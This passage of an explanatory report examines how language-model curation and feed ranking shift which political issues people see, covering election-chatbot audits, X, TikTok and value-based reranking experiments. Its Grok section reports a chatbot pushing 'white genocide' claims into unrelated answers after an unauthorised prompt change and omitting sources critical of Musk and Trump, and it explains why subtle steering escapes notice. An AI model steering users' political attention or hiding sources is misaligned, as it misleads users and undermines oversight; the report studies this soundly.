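Lai tested how models judge credibility, not how they select content, but those judgments would affect selection on a platform that removes suspected fakes. Suppose the platform's pool holds 500 genuine entertainment stories and 500 genuine hard news stories, and the model wrongly removes 15% of the entertainment and 5% of the hard news. These rates are invented, but the gap between them is close to DeepSeek's. Hard news would then rise from 50% to 52.8% of the pool. This change is small compared with those Pagan and colleagues produced by rewording an instruction, but it is in the same direction, towards public affairs.

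### Issues and parties in election answers

A 2026 study by Geiß, of the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, compared chatbots, search engines and news sites during Norway's 2025 election campaign. When people asked ordinary questions, the chatbots emphasised much the same issues and candidates as the news media. When the questions included personal details, such as the user's occupation or ideology, the chatbots shifted to issues and parties that fitted those details.

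Even for ordinary questions, chatbots gave all the major parties roughly equal attention, whereas news sites concentrated on the large parties. Whether this counts as bias depends on the reference agenda. Suppose eight parties each receive an eighth of the mentions. Relative to vote share, a party with 5% support has an amplification ratio of 2.5, and a party with 30% has one of about 0.4. Both ratios are 1 relative to an equal share for every party.

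Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini tended to favour certain parties when asked whom to vote for, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026). A chatbot that mentions parties equally often may still favour some of them when a voter asks for advice. Favouring a party in this way is closer to viewpoint bias than naming it more often, because the advice steers the user towards a side.

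In *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models before major elections*, Damião, Almeida and colleagues (2026) compared answers with several reference agendas. In the week before the 2024 European Parliament election and again before that year's US presidential election, they put neutral questions to Copilot, which could search the web, and ChatGPT-4o, which could not. They also sent shorter versions of the questions to Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Yahoo. They collected about 4,360 pages of search results but only 205 chatbot answers, so their findings about search engines are much firmer than those about chatbots.

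For the United States, the researchers classified issues by whether Republican or Democratic voters considered them more important. Of the issues in Google's results, 83% mattered more to Republicans, or 62% when the economy was excluded. The two chatbots were more balanced, and ChatGPT mentioned issues roughly in proportion to their importance to voters overall.

Compared with news coverage, ChatGPT gave more attention to issues that both parties' voters cared about and to those that mattered slightly more to Democrats, and less to issues that mattered slightly more to Republicans or much more to Democrats. Its answers therefore look fairly balanced when compared with a survey of voters but somewhat skewed when compared with the press. Neither is obviously the right standard for judging answers to a voter who asks which issues to care about, a question that both chatbots always answered.

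In the European countries, ChatGPT mentioned the radical right more often than polls or past results would predict, but not more often than the media did. Google mentioned it more often than any of the three would predict. The radical right's share of Google's mentions was 30 percentage points higher than its share in the polls and 17 points higher than its share of media coverage. The chatbots also mentioned Green parties more than most of the comparisons would predict. Equal attention to every party, as in Norway, could explain the extra mentions of small Green parties, but not those of the radical right, which ChatGPT mentioned more than any other political family.

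Damião and colleagues counted mentions without judging their tone, so an answer that criticises a radical-right party counts the same as one that recommends it. Their study therefore measures how prominent parties and issues are in the answers, not which side the answers take. This explains how their results can differ from those of political questionnaires, on which language models usually give left-leaning answers. A model could agree with the left on most questions and still mention the radical right most often.

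Users could influence the issues in their search results before chatbots existed. *Algorithmic Agenda Setting*, a study of Google searches during the 2020 US election, found that the topics in the results broadly resembled those in the news. Adding a topic to a query usually changed the mix. With the Norwegian chatbots, a user could change the issues even without naming a topic, by mentioning a job.

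### The outlets chatbots cite

Even when the user names the topic, the model chooses which news outlets' coverage to show. In *Auditing LLM Editorial Bias in News Media Exposure*, Minici, Consonni and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o Mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash for the ten latest articles on each of 24 topics, including the Gaza war and sea-level rise. They repeated this every evening for a week in May 2025 and searched Google News for the same topics. Newer models have since superseded all three.

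The models used fewer outlets than Google News. GPT-4o Mini and Google News returned almost the same number of results, 1,657 and 1,677, but GPT-4o Mini took them from 127 websites and Google News from 291. On an average topic, GPT-4o Mini cited 11 outlets, Claude 13, Gemini 15 and Google News 20, though the difference between Gemini and Google News could have been due to chance. GPT-4o Mini also took a larger share of its results from the outlets it cited most. When a chatbot relies heavily on a few outlets, more of its users will see any mistake or unusual framing in one of them.

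All three gave less prominence to *The New York Times* and *The Guardian* than Google News did. Claude often cited official bodies and campaign groups directly, including the White House, the CDC (the US public health agency) and Human Rights Watch. Quoting a government's own page can prevent reporting errors, but it also lets the government choose how to frame its policy. Counting topics would not show this change, since a White House statement on tariffs and a newspaper article criticising them both count as coverage of tariffs.

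Compared with Google News, GPT-4o Mini and Claude cited more right-leaning outlets and Gemini slightly more left-leaning ones. Khan and colleagues instead found left-leaning and centrist preferences, but the two studies measured different things. Khan's team gave the models a fixed set of three articles to choose from, while in Minici's study the models could select only from outlets that a web search had found. Google News may also lean left, in which case a balanced set of outlets would look right-leaning by comparison.

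How reliable the sources appeared also depended on which ratings were used. GPT-4o Mini chose more factual sources than Google News, and Claude chose slightly less factual ones, according to Media Bias/Fact Check, a service that grades news outlets. According to a list maintained by Wikipedia's editors, all three models chose more reliable sources than Google News.

The researchers then told the models whether the reader was rich or poor, male or female, young or old, and left-wing or right-wing. None of the 16 combinations significantly changed the results. In Norway, personal details did shift the emphasis, but there the model had to choose which issues and parties to discuss. Minici and colleagues had already named the topic, so only the choice of outlets could change.

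### One shared agenda or many personal ones?

The audits suggest that language models share an agenda by default. Chatbots asked ordinary questions in Norway emphasised the same issues as the news media. In Pagan's experiment, models from three companies all favoured public affairs when given the bare instruction, and models from several companies ranked news outlets similarly. A person who checks one chatbot's digest against another's may therefore believe they have a second opinion when both have left out the same issue.

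The agenda becomes more personal once a chatbot knows something about the user. Geiß also ran a small survey of Norwegian voters and concluded that chatbots had little influence on the campaign, partly because few people used them and most of those who did asked ordinary questions. The second reason may not last. A chatbot that remembers earlier conversations can know a user's occupation without being told again, and it can turn those conversations into a morning digest without the user asking a question. Pagan's and Minici's teams both tested models with no user history, so their results describe what models show before they know the user better than what a regular user sees.

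The average can hide this difference. Suppose 100 people each read ten items from a chatbot. In one version, everyone gets four items about crime, three about pensions and three about schools. In the other, 40 people read only about crime, 30 only about pensions and 30 only about schools. Crime makes up 40% of what people read either way. But in the second version, two people picked at random have only about a one in three chance of having read about the same issue:

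0.4² + 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.34

People in the first version could argue about which of the three problems to tackle first, while most pairs of people in the second would have to convince each other that their problems existed.

The closest evidence on how such systems affect people predates ChatGPT. For *Hey Google, What is in the News?*, Resendez, Araujo and colleagues (2025) surveyed 352 Dutch people daily for a week in October 2021. Of these, 126 got news mainly from Facebook, 114 from the website of the public broadcaster NOS, and 112 from Google Assistant, a voice assistant that was not yet a language-model chatbot. Each day, participants listed the five most important issues facing the country and the five most important in the news. The researchers then checked whether each answer was among that day's five most common answers.

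Resendez and colleagues expected NOS users to agree most, since they all see much the same website, Facebook users to agree least, since each has a different feed, and Google Assistant users to fall in between. Instead, Google Assistant users tended to agree least, and the other two groups did not differ significantly. The predictions about trust and attention also failed. The researchers suggest that the assistant may have tailored the news to its users, while Facebook may have spread popular stories widely enough to give people a common set of issues.

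The survey cannot show that the assistant caused the disagreement. Participants chose their own sources, and people who ask a speaker for the news may already have had unusual priorities. They could also get news elsewhere, and the researchers did not record what each person heard. How much people customised their news did not predict whether they agreed with others, which further weakens the explanation based on tailoring. Automatic tailoring could still have mattered, but so could something simpler. For example, people may have heard only a few headlines a day, and a short spoken bulletin leaves out most issues even when everybody hears the same one.

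## Can someone use a curation model to steer public attention on purpose?

Someone who controls a language model's instructions can change which subjects it raises, as an incident with xAI's chatbot Grok showed in May 2025. No documented case shows that such a change altered what the public considers important. Intent is also hard to prove, because outsiders may be unable to tell a deliberate preference for some issues from a bias the model picked up in training.

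### Why emphasis is hard to catch

An operator can make people worry about crime without lying, by having the feed show enough true and fairly written crime reports. Critics then have no false claim to check, so they have to argue about how much crime news is the right amount, which depends on the reference agenda.

A single user also sees too few posts to notice the steering. Suppose crime normally makes up 5% of the posts people see, each feed has 20 posts, and the operator raises the share to 7.5%. If every post has the same chance of being about crime, three or more crime posts will appear in 8% of feeds without steering and in 19% with it, so a user who counts three learns very little about whether her feed is being steered. Even if she knew her normal share exactly, she would need to log about 670 posts to have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual significance level. If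 10 million users each load one feed, the same change adds 5 million views of crime posts.

Language-model ranking makes this kind of steering easier, because the operator can add one sentence that applies to every user instead of having engineers write a special rule. Few employees need to know about the sentence, but if it leaks, it is unusually clear evidence of steering. X could give innocent reasons for raising its "not interested" penalty, even though the change halved the score of the pensions post in the earlier example. An instruction to "prefer stories about crime" would be harder to explain, so a careful operator would probably write something vaguer, such as "prefer stories about public safety".

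### Grok and South Africa

On 14 May 2025, Grok began answering X users' questions on unrelated subjects with remarks about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa. In a statement quoted by IT-Online, xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt, the written instructions the chatbot receives with each question. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. It bypassed the company's review process, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

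xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts, tighten its reviews and have staff monitor the chatbot's answers around the clock. It did not disclose who had changed the prompt or how, as *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* points out. Grok told users that its instructions were to accept the claim as real and to bring it up even in unrelated answers, but chatbots can invent such details.

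The evidence that someone steered Grok on purpose is strong, because its developer confirmed it. But the case concerns a chatbot's answers, not the ranking of a feed. It also doesn't show that Elon Musk, who owns the company, ordered the change, and nobody measured whether Grok's users came to consider South Africa more important.

People noticed quickly because the steering was clumsy. If Grok had mentioned South Africa only when users asked for the day's news, the extra item could have passed for an editorial choice. In a subtler incident that February, Grok briefly left out sources that accused Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation, which xAI also blamed on an unauthorised change.

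Publishing prompts lets outsiders check for this kind of instruction, if the published text is the one in use. It cannot reveal a preference that the model acquired in training. It also did not stop xAI from making other prompt changes that it withdrew after Grok gave racist replies, as The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports. And the published prompts are for the chatbot, not for Grox, which labels posts for the feed.

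### The jump in engagement with Musk's posts

The evidence that Musk tilted X's feed is much weaker. In a 2024 technical report, the Australian media researchers Graham and Andrejevic compared engagement with posts by Musk and by other prominent users, then by Republican-leaning and Democratic-leaning accounts. Engagement rose abruptly around 13 July 2024 for all the accounts they examined, according to the abstract quoted in Pixel Envy's *Potential Algorithmic Bias on X During the 2024 U.S. Election*. Musk's account and some Republican-leaning ones seemed to gain more than the others, a finding that Tech Policy Press' *New research points to possible algorithmic bias on X* calls preliminary.

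Musk endorsed Trump that day. But heise online's *X/Twitter apparently moved to the right on an identifiable date* notes that he did so just after a gunman had tried to kill Trump at a rally. An assassination attempt makes people read and share more political posts regardless of how a platform ranks them, and the endorsement gave Trump's supporters a new reason to share Musk's posts.

Comparing Musk with other users removes only the influences that affected everyone equally. Suppose views of his posts doubled while views of other accounts' posts rose by half. He would have gained a third relative to them. A change to X's ranking could explain that gain, but so could a surge of interest in him, which an engagement ranker would have amplified without any change to its code. X could separate these explanations with its internal records, or with a random group of users kept on a chronological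 feed, as Twitter once had. If the jump also appeared in that group, ranking could not be the main cause.

Ye, Luceri and Ferrara (2024), in *Auditing Political Exposure Bias*, measured exposure more directly by running 120 test accounts on X in October and November 2024. They found that the default feeds of new accounts leaned right. Twitter's ranking already favoured the mainstream right in most of the countries where it had been studied before Musk bought the company, so this too is evidence of a skew but not of a decision to create one.

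### What has changed at TikTok

On 22 January 2026, TikTok's US operation passed to a joint venture with mostly American owners. Within days, users accused TikTok of hiding videos about immigration raids, the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein and the fatal shooting of Alex Pretti in Minneapolis. Good Authority's *Was there censorship on TikTok after the U.S. takeover?* (2026), an analysis by eight academics, found that posts on these subjects did fall to almost zero on 25 January. But posts containing "recipe" and "oscar" also fell to almost zero, and the political posts recovered within about 24 hours. This pattern fits TikTok's explanation of a server outage much better than it fits political censorship.

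The researchers counted posts and total views by keyword, so they could have missed a subtler change. For example, replacing videos critical of the raids with videos supporting them might not have changed the totals. Benjamin Guinaudeau, one of the eight researchers, said that without more data from TikTok it was "nearly impossible to detect subtle changes" to its recommender (Boise State Public Radio, *Researchers say no evidence of TikTok censorship, but they remain wary*, 2026).

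In that February report, a TikTok spokeswoman said that the algorithm had not changed under the new investors. By 6 March, the joint venture was "retraining, testing, and updating" the algorithm on American users' data, according to a letter from its general counsel, which the U.S. Department of Justice quotes in *Application of the No TikTok on Government Devices Act* (2026). The department relied on the company's account and did not test the feed. In May, Markey (2026) complained in *Letter to TikTok USDS* that the company had not explained which parts it would retrain, on what data or when. Markey is a Democratic senator who has long opposed the law that forced the sale.

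Retraining TikTok's model on American viewers will probably change the mix of issues in the feed even if nobody intends it, because their habits differ from those of viewers elsewhere. A difference between the old and new feeds would not prove deliberate steering. The old feed was not neutral either. *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (2025) reports 323 audit experiments on the feed from before the change of ownership.

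Critics disagree about who might steer the new feed, and some suspect the Chinese government. TikTok's Chinese parent company, ByteDance, kept 19.9% of the joint venture and still owns the algorithm, which it licenses to the American company. A firm backed by China's internet regulator also has a board seat at a ByteDance company in China, according to a congressional analysis summarised by Legis1. The court filing *Tan v. Trump Motion to Amend* (2026) alleges that the deal lets ByteDance push propaganda to American users. The allegation doesn't show that ByteDance has done so, and the original petitioners had invested in TikTok's competitors.

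Others suspect the new owners, particularly Oracle's Larry Ellison, an ally of Trump. Open Terms Archive's *The TikTok saga* argues that Oracle can audit the algorithm but cannot change it alone, while the Trump administration says the joint venture controls how it operates. Reading the code may not settle the matter. Markey cites a Justice Department official's 2024 statement that TikTok had an estimated two billion lines of code. According to the official, Oracle thought a review would take three years, and even then it could not show whether features served commercial or malicious ends. So far, there is no public evidence that anyone has deliberately changed which issues TikTok's American users see.

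### Changing the subject from outside

A government can also steer attention without access to the ranking system, by adding posts to the pool that the system ranks. King, Pan and Roberts (2017), in *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction*, estimated that the Chinese government fabricates about 448 million social media posts a year. The posts mostly avoided arguments and praised China, the Communist Party and its revolutionary history, although many observers had assumed they argued for the government's side. Powell (2016), in *Chinese government wields fake social media posts against collective action, study finds*, describes how they appeared under the names of seemingly ordinary people and came in bursts meant to look viral.

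Suppose a network has 1,000 new posts, 50 of them about a local protest. If officials add 500 cheerful posts about a national holiday, the protest's share falls from 5% to 3.3%, though nobody has deleted or rebutted anything.

The evidence for the tactic is good because the researchers worked from leaked emails from a local propaganda office. The national total is less certain because they extrapolated it from that one office. The study also predates language-model ranking, and its evidence is stronger on what the government posted than on whether people stopped thinking about their grievances.

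People with no official power could also try to steer attention through the sources that language models use. A chatbot that searches the web depends on what the search returns, so a group that publishes large amounts of material about an issue could make it look more widely discussed than it is. This should be harder for subjects that hundreds of newspapers cover. An operator who discovers such a campaign can exclude its pages. If the operator is the one steering attention, users can do little except stop using the service.

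### Reasons to doubt that it would work

The threat of losing users should discourage owners from steering, but probably less so when the steering is subtle, because users would see no sign of it. Many users downloaded alternatives during the dispute over TikTok, but they were probably reacting to an outage, which suggests that people leave when something visibly goes wrong. False accusations of steering may also weaken the deterrent, because a company that expects to be accused of favouring the government whatever it does has less to lose by actually doing so. The academics at Good Authority call this the "Suspect's Dividend".

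Rival sources also dilute any one product's emphasis. Suppose a woman gets a fifth of her news from a chatbot that doubles crime's share of its stories from 5% to 10%, and the rest from sources that stay at 5%. Crime rises to only 6% of what she sees:

(0.2 × 10%) + (0.8 × 5%) = 6%

Social feeds have more power to steer public attention than chatbots, which are rarely anyone's main source of news. Talking Points Memo's *TikTok Doesn’t Want Us To Talk About the News* (2026) reports that in 2026, on average across the markets the Reuters Institute covers, social and video networks overtook both television and news organisations' own sites and apps as sources of news for the first time.

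The measured effects of feeds on people's priorities are small too, as the 2023 experiment on X showed. But as far as anyone knows, X had not tuned that feed to promote a particular issue. Someone steering on purpose could choose an issue that most people had not thought about and aim it at those with little interest in politics, who reacted most in Feezell's Facebook experiment. They could also push the issue harder, but a harder push is easier to notice, as with Grok.

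### When several products use the same model

All three objections lose force if many products rely on one model. Suppose the woman's chatbot, search summaries and social feed together supply 80% of her news, and all of them draw on a model that doubles the share of crime:

(0.8 × 10%) + (0.2 × 5%) = 9%

Her exposure to crime news now rises by four percentage points instead of one. If she switches from the chatbot to a competitor built on the same model, her exposure stays just as high, and comparing the two won't reveal the steering.

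The experiments on feeds provide little evidence about this situation, because each changed one source and left the rest of people's news unchanged. The closest test is the earlier experiment in which a few small news outlets covered the same policy area at once, and its effect on Twitter posts faded within a week. A shared model could emphasize the same issue for months, and nobody has measured what effect that would have.

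How far the steering spreads depends on where someone inserts it. The change to Grok's prompt affected one chatbot, and other companies' products built on the same model would have kept their own instructions. A preference trained into the model could reach all of those products, but it might not affect them all in the same way. In Pagan's experiment, rewording the instruction greatly changed the mix of topics, so one operator's prompt could hide or cancel a preference that another's would bring out. Further training could also weaken the preference, for example when a company retrains a general language model to recommend videos.

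## What happens when a feed is reranked for stated values instead of engagement?

When researchers rerank feeds to show less hostility, people feel slightly warmer towards the other political party, and platforms lose little activity. The effect on which issues people see is mostly unknown. These experiments are direct evidence about language-model ranking because they used language models to reorder feeds by written values, such as civility or caring. But their main results include neither a count of posts by issue nor a measure of how important people think issues are. The designs of the rankers suggest that some issues lost attention, and one ranker removed local politics on purpose.

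### From a definition to a new order

A browser extension can change a web page after the platform sends it and before the user sees it. This lets researchers test a ranking system without the platform's help, though only on desktop computers. Martin Saveski, who helped develop one such tool, told Scientific American that it gives independent researchers a power that only platforms used to have.

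His team used the tool on X in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024). When a participant opened the For You feed, X sent a batch of 35 posts, five of them ads. The extension held the batch back and passed it to the researchers' server, where a small classifier picked out the political posts. These included posts about social issues, news and current events as well as politicians.

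GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that much stronger ones have since replaced, then answered eight yes-or-no questions about each political post. Each question included a definition. For example, one asked whether the post expressed partisan animosity, defined as "dislike for opposing partisans". Others asked about support for political violence, opposition to cooperation between the parties, and distrust of people in general. A post scored one point for each yes, and the researchers treated a score of four or more as hostile. The server moved each hostile post down the feed by this many places:

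places moved = position × score × 10

A post in third place with a score of 5 dropped 150 places. The median participant looked at 94 posts a day, so most people would never have reached it. The first load of the feed took about three seconds longer than usual.

Other teams let users choose the values. *Alexandria* (Kolluri, Su and colleagues, 2025) presents a library of 78 values, such as compassion and humour. A language model grades each value as absent, weakly present or strongly present in a post, and users decide which values should move posts up or down. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues, 2026) uses the 19 basic human values from the questionnaire in Epstein's study of X. Each value gets a positive or negative weight, and a post's score combines the weights with how strongly it expresses each value.

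### How much hostility falls

In the summer of 2024, 1,256 American Democrats and Republicans completed Piccardi's ten-day experiment. After three days with normal feeds, one group spent a week with hostile posts moved down, and another spent it with extra hostile posts inserted. Each had its own control group.

Demotion cut the number of hostile posts people saw by 91%. Afterwards, they rated the other party 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group did on a 0-to-100 scale (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06). People who saw extra hostile posts rated it 2.5 degrees colder, though their exposure rose by only 23%. The added posts may have had a larger effect because the researchers drew them from the 100 highest-scoring posts available. Anger and sadness also changed while people were using the feed, but not in the survey afterwards. That survey was the day after the experiment ended,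 so nobody knows how long the change in warmth lasted.

In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested more rankers for longer. They invited other researchers to submit designs, picked three with the help of expert judges, and added two of their own. They then randomly assigned 9,386 Americans to one of the five rankers or to a control group. The rankers changed people's feeds on Facebook, X and Reddit during a six-month experiment around the 2024 election.

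| Ranker | Change to the feed | Reduction in polarisation |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moves up posts and comments that show qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also moves down insults, identity attacks and moral outrage | 0.042 standard deviations |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaces the most political fifth of posts, mainly with ones that contradict stereotypes about the parties | Not significant |
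| Diverse Approval | Replaces posts on political and social issues with ones that a language model expects both parties' supporters to value | Not significant |
| Add News | Adds stories from 95 outlets rated as reliable, up to 15% of a day's posts | 0.044 standard deviations |

Across all five, polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between how warmly people felt about their own party and the other one narrowed by 1.5 degrees. Stray and colleagues call this similar to Piccardi's 2.1 degrees, but Piccardi's figure covers only feelings about the other party. In the longer experiment, the gap narrowed partly because people felt cooler towards their own party.

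The result is also statistically fragile. Polarisation was one of about ten main outcomes, and the pooled effect was significant only at the 5% level. If the rankers had no true effect on any of ten independent outcomes, at least one would still reach that level 40% of the time. All five rankers' estimates were in the same direction, which makes chance a less likely explanation, although they shared a control group. The rankers had no detectable effect on empathy for the other side, support for political violence or knowledge of the news.

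### What it costs in activity and relevance

In the first version of their paper, Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in time spent on X or in likes. *Science* published a revised version in November 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. According to The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*, people with less hostile feeds spent slightly less time on the platform and gave slightly fewer likes.

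In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, people spent 22 seconds less per day on Facebook, 12 seconds less on Reddit and 19 seconds more on X. The increase on X suggests that its own ranking did not maximize the time people spent there. But participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, mostly because of two rankers, Challenging Stereotypes and Add News, which both added posts from accounts people did not follow to their feeds.

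Reranking can also make recommendations fit a user's interests less well. Ghasemian, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) tested this on YouTube's sidebar in *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems*, using the viewing histories of American adults. They gave three language models summaries of ten videos a person had watched in a row and of the 30 that YouTube recommended next. In one instruction, they asked only for the order that best suited the viewer. In the other, they also asked for a wider range of topics and political views, and for conspiratorial or extreme videos to be ranked lower.

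Telling the models to personalise the list made it more relevant than YouTube's own, but narrowed the range of political views. With two of the three models, it also moved conspiratorial or extreme videos up for people who had watched such videos. The added constraints greatly reduced this problem with all three models. They made the list less relevant than personalisation alone did, but still more relevant than YouTube's.

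So whether the constraints reduce relevance depends on the baseline. A platform that already used a language model to personalise would lose some relevance by adding them, while one that switched from YouTube's existing order would gain some. Relevance here means similarity to what the person had watched recently or went on to watch. Nobody used the new lists, so the test cannot show whether people would have clicked, stayed or complained.

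### Can people recognise the values they chose?

Choosing the values that rank a feed may mean little in practice if users cannot tell the result from their ordinary feed. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues showed people two unlabeled versions of their own X feed and asked which one followed their values. In one experiment, 141 people reported their values in a questionnaire. In the other, 250 people set the values themselves and watched the feed change.

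People could tell a feed ranked for values from one ranked for engagement, but less well as the ranking combined more values, until the decline levelled off. The decline makes sense because a feed that favours caring alone will have an obvious theme, while one that balances caring, achievement, tradition and novelty may look like an ordinary feed.

The new order had almost nothing to do with X's. Across 188 feeds, the average rank correlation (Kendall's tau) was 0.06, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. If you picked two posts at random, the two rankings would agree on which came first about 53% of the time:

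(1 + 0.06) / 2 = 0.53

In *Alexandria*'s experiment with 257 people, those with the full library of values could describe what they wanted more precisely than those with a single system of values. But when checked against human ratings for 12 of the values, the language model correctly judged whether a post expressed a value 81% of the time, and 69% of the time for the value it judged least accurately. Its ratings were still closer to the average human rating than a typical individual rater's were.

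### Did some issues disappear with the hostility?

Demoting hostile posts probably reduced the amount of politics people saw. Before Piccardi's team changed anything, 32% of the posts people viewed were political, and about a third of those, or 10.6% of the feed, were hostile. Suppose demotion hid 91% of the hostile posts, and the posts that took their place had the same mix as the rest of the feed. The political share would then fall to about 25%:

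(21.4 + 0.9) / (68 + 21.4 + 0.9) ≈ 0.25

The amplification ratio for politics as a whole is about 0.8 relative to the original feed. This is a rough estimate from averages, but any ranker that demotes only political posts will lower this ratio.

Hiding hostile posts would reduce the visibility of some issues more than others. Suppose immigration and pensions each make up 10% of a hypothetical feed, and half the immigration posts are hostile, a tenth of the pensions posts are, and no other posts are. If the ranker hides every hostile post, immigration falls to 5.3% of what remains, while pensions fall only to 9.6%. The ranker has no rule about immigration, but it makes the issue much less visible because people argue about it more angrily.

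Piccardi's scoring may strengthen this effect. Under the definition given to the model, posts with biased evaluation of facts may "discuss a controversial issue with a certain political stance". An ordinary argument for one side on abortion could therefore earn a point that a post about potholes would not. It would need three more points to be demoted, but the researchers found that this label tended to appear together with partisan animosity, social distrust and avoidance of the other side. A post with all four labels would be demoted even if it expressed no support for violence or undemocratic practices.

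Demoting hostile posts could even bring the feed's mix of issues closer to that of the news, if engagement ranking had already made immigration unusually prominent. Testing this would require counting posts on each issue before and after reranking. Piccardi's team reported how much hostile content people saw, but not how much they saw about issues such as immigration or pensions.

The rankers in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge would change the issues in different ways:

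- The two bridging rankers only reordered posts, by about 15 places in a batch of 50. The batch kept the same issues, but those that people discuss through personal stories may have moved towards the top.
- Challenging Stereotypes filtered out posts that GPT-4o judged too niche, too technical or too pessimistic. A warning about a flood or a detailed post on pension rules could fail such a test. To personalise its choices, it also compared users and posts on a fixed list of nine subjects, including immigration, abortion, Israel and the economy. Pensions and housing were not on the list.
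- Diverse Approval drew its replacements from one pool for all users. From mid-November 2024, it excluded city and state politics, so it would have rejected a post about a council closing a youth club. The researchers did not systematically test how well the model judged national interest or appeal to both parties.
- Add News picked stories that resembled posts the platform had already shown the user. If a feed was full of crime, the added news would probably include more crime.

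Diverse Approval replaced political posts with other political posts, so the issues in a feed could change completely while the total share of political posts stayed the same. Counting political posts is therefore not enough to detect a change in issues. A ranker could preserve the mix of issues by replacing a hostile post about immigration with a civil one on the same issue, but none of the five rankers had such a rule.

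Stray and colleagues planned to count the political posts people saw, but they have left the result to a companion study. They also collected 196 million items from participants' feeds, which someone could sort by issue.

Rankers based on personal values can also change the mix of issues in a feed. If a user gives more weight to protecting nature and less to personal safety, posts about climate change will probably rise and posts about crime will fall, even though she never mentioned either issue. She also cannot ask *Alexandria* for a balanced feed. Its designers left out "Diversity of Content" because it scores each post separately, as X's Phoenix does.

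The YouTube test came closest to measuring issues. Ghasemian and colleagues labelled each video's topics and checked whether the models moved up the topics that had dominated a person's recent viewing. When they varied topic and political leaning separately, the models matched videos to viewers mostly by topic on abortion and immigration, but mostly by political side on elections. So an instruction to personalise could give a viewer more immigration videos from both sides, but election videos mainly from her own side. Because these measurements only show how well a list fits one person's history, they can't show whether immigration gained or lost attention across all users.

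### Whose values?

One objection is that these rankers impose their designers' values. Piccardi's team treated opposition to cooperation between the parties as a warning sign, but a voter may sincerely believe that her party should refuse a particular compromise. Reranking could also affect Democrats and Republicans differently, since the scoring marked 34% of political posts in Republicans' feeds as hostile and 29% in Democrats' feeds. This gap may reflect a real difference in the posts, and the researchers found no clear difference between the parties in how people's feelings changed.

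Chenyan Jia, who worked on the experiment, told Northeastern University that concerns about censorship kept the team from removing any posts. A determined user can still find a demoted post, but for most people demotion has nearly the same effect as deletion. In the final survey, 74% of participants said they had noticed no effect on their experience of X.

Some designers try to avoid judging content. For an experiment with 2,000 Bluesky users, William Brady and his colleagues built a feed that reduces the influence of politically extreme users. In Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling*, Brady says they are not making "any kind of top-down decision about content itself". Yet Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes the feed as making toxic posts less likely and constructive dialogue more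 likely, and someone has to define "toxic" and "constructive". Even a rule that only limits prolific accounts could hide an issue that a few dedicated campaigners keep raising.

Defenders of value-based ranking reply that engagement ranking reflects values too. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues argue that it favours short-term, individual ones such as enjoyment and novelty. In the Bluesky experiment, an engagement-ranked feed increased political content and moral outrage by about 37% before the 2024 election and nearly 80% after it, compared with a chronological feed. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the existing order is neutral, but it does not justify any particular replacement. A written definition of hostility can be just as mistaken as a formula for likes, but it is easier to criticise because people can read it and argue about which posts it should cover.

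The other reply is that users can choose for themselves. This works best when they understand what they are choosing, but they can't easily tell from a slider for "caring" which issues they will see more or less often. Choice may also narrow what people see. Milli and colleagues found that ranking tweets by users' stated preferences reduced angry and hostile posts but might reinforce echo chambers. Many people never change their settings, so the platform would still have to pick a default.

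## How can one measure whether a curation model shifts attention between issues?

Researchers can find out whether a curation model changes which issues people see by counting the posts on each issue and comparing the result with a reference agenda. They need an experiment or repeated surveys to find out whether it also changes what people consider important. The methods are the same for engagement ranking and language-model ranking.

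### Counting posts by issue

Researchers should write the list of issues before they look at the feed, so that the results cannot influence the categories. They also need a rule for posts that touch on two issues. A post that blames migrants for hospital queues could count as health, immigration or half of each, as long as the same rule applies to the feed and the reference agenda.

A language model can then label the posts, and people check a sample of its labels. Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, checked their labels for political and polarising posts against 200 hand-labelled posts. That sample is too small to check the labels for most single issues. If 15% of posts are about immigration, about 30 of the 200 will be, and a classifier that finds 27 of those 30 could have a true detection rate between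 about 74% and 97%. Adding extra posts on rare issues to the sample helps. So does having two people label each post, which shows how often people agree with each other, because a classifier is unlikely to agree with them more often than that.

Classification errors usually make a shift look smaller than it is. Suppose immigration's true share is 15% of the pool and 27% of the feed, an amplification ratio of 1.8. If the classifier catches 90% of immigration posts but also mislabels 5% of all other posts as immigration, the measured shares will be 17.75% and 27.95%, and the ratio drops to 1.57. Researchers who know both error rates can undo this:

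true share = (measured share − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

The correction fails if the classifier makes different errors in the feed than in the pool. This could happen when the same language model ranks and labels the content. For example, a model that treats protests about policing as crime when it ranks them will probably also label them as crime.

Posts near the top should count for more, because more people see them. A common weight is 1/log2(1 + rank), which gives the first post a weight of 1, the second 0.63 and the tenth 0.29. In a feed of five posts, one immigration post makes up 20% of the feed by simple count, but 34% of the total weight if it comes first and 13% if it comes last.

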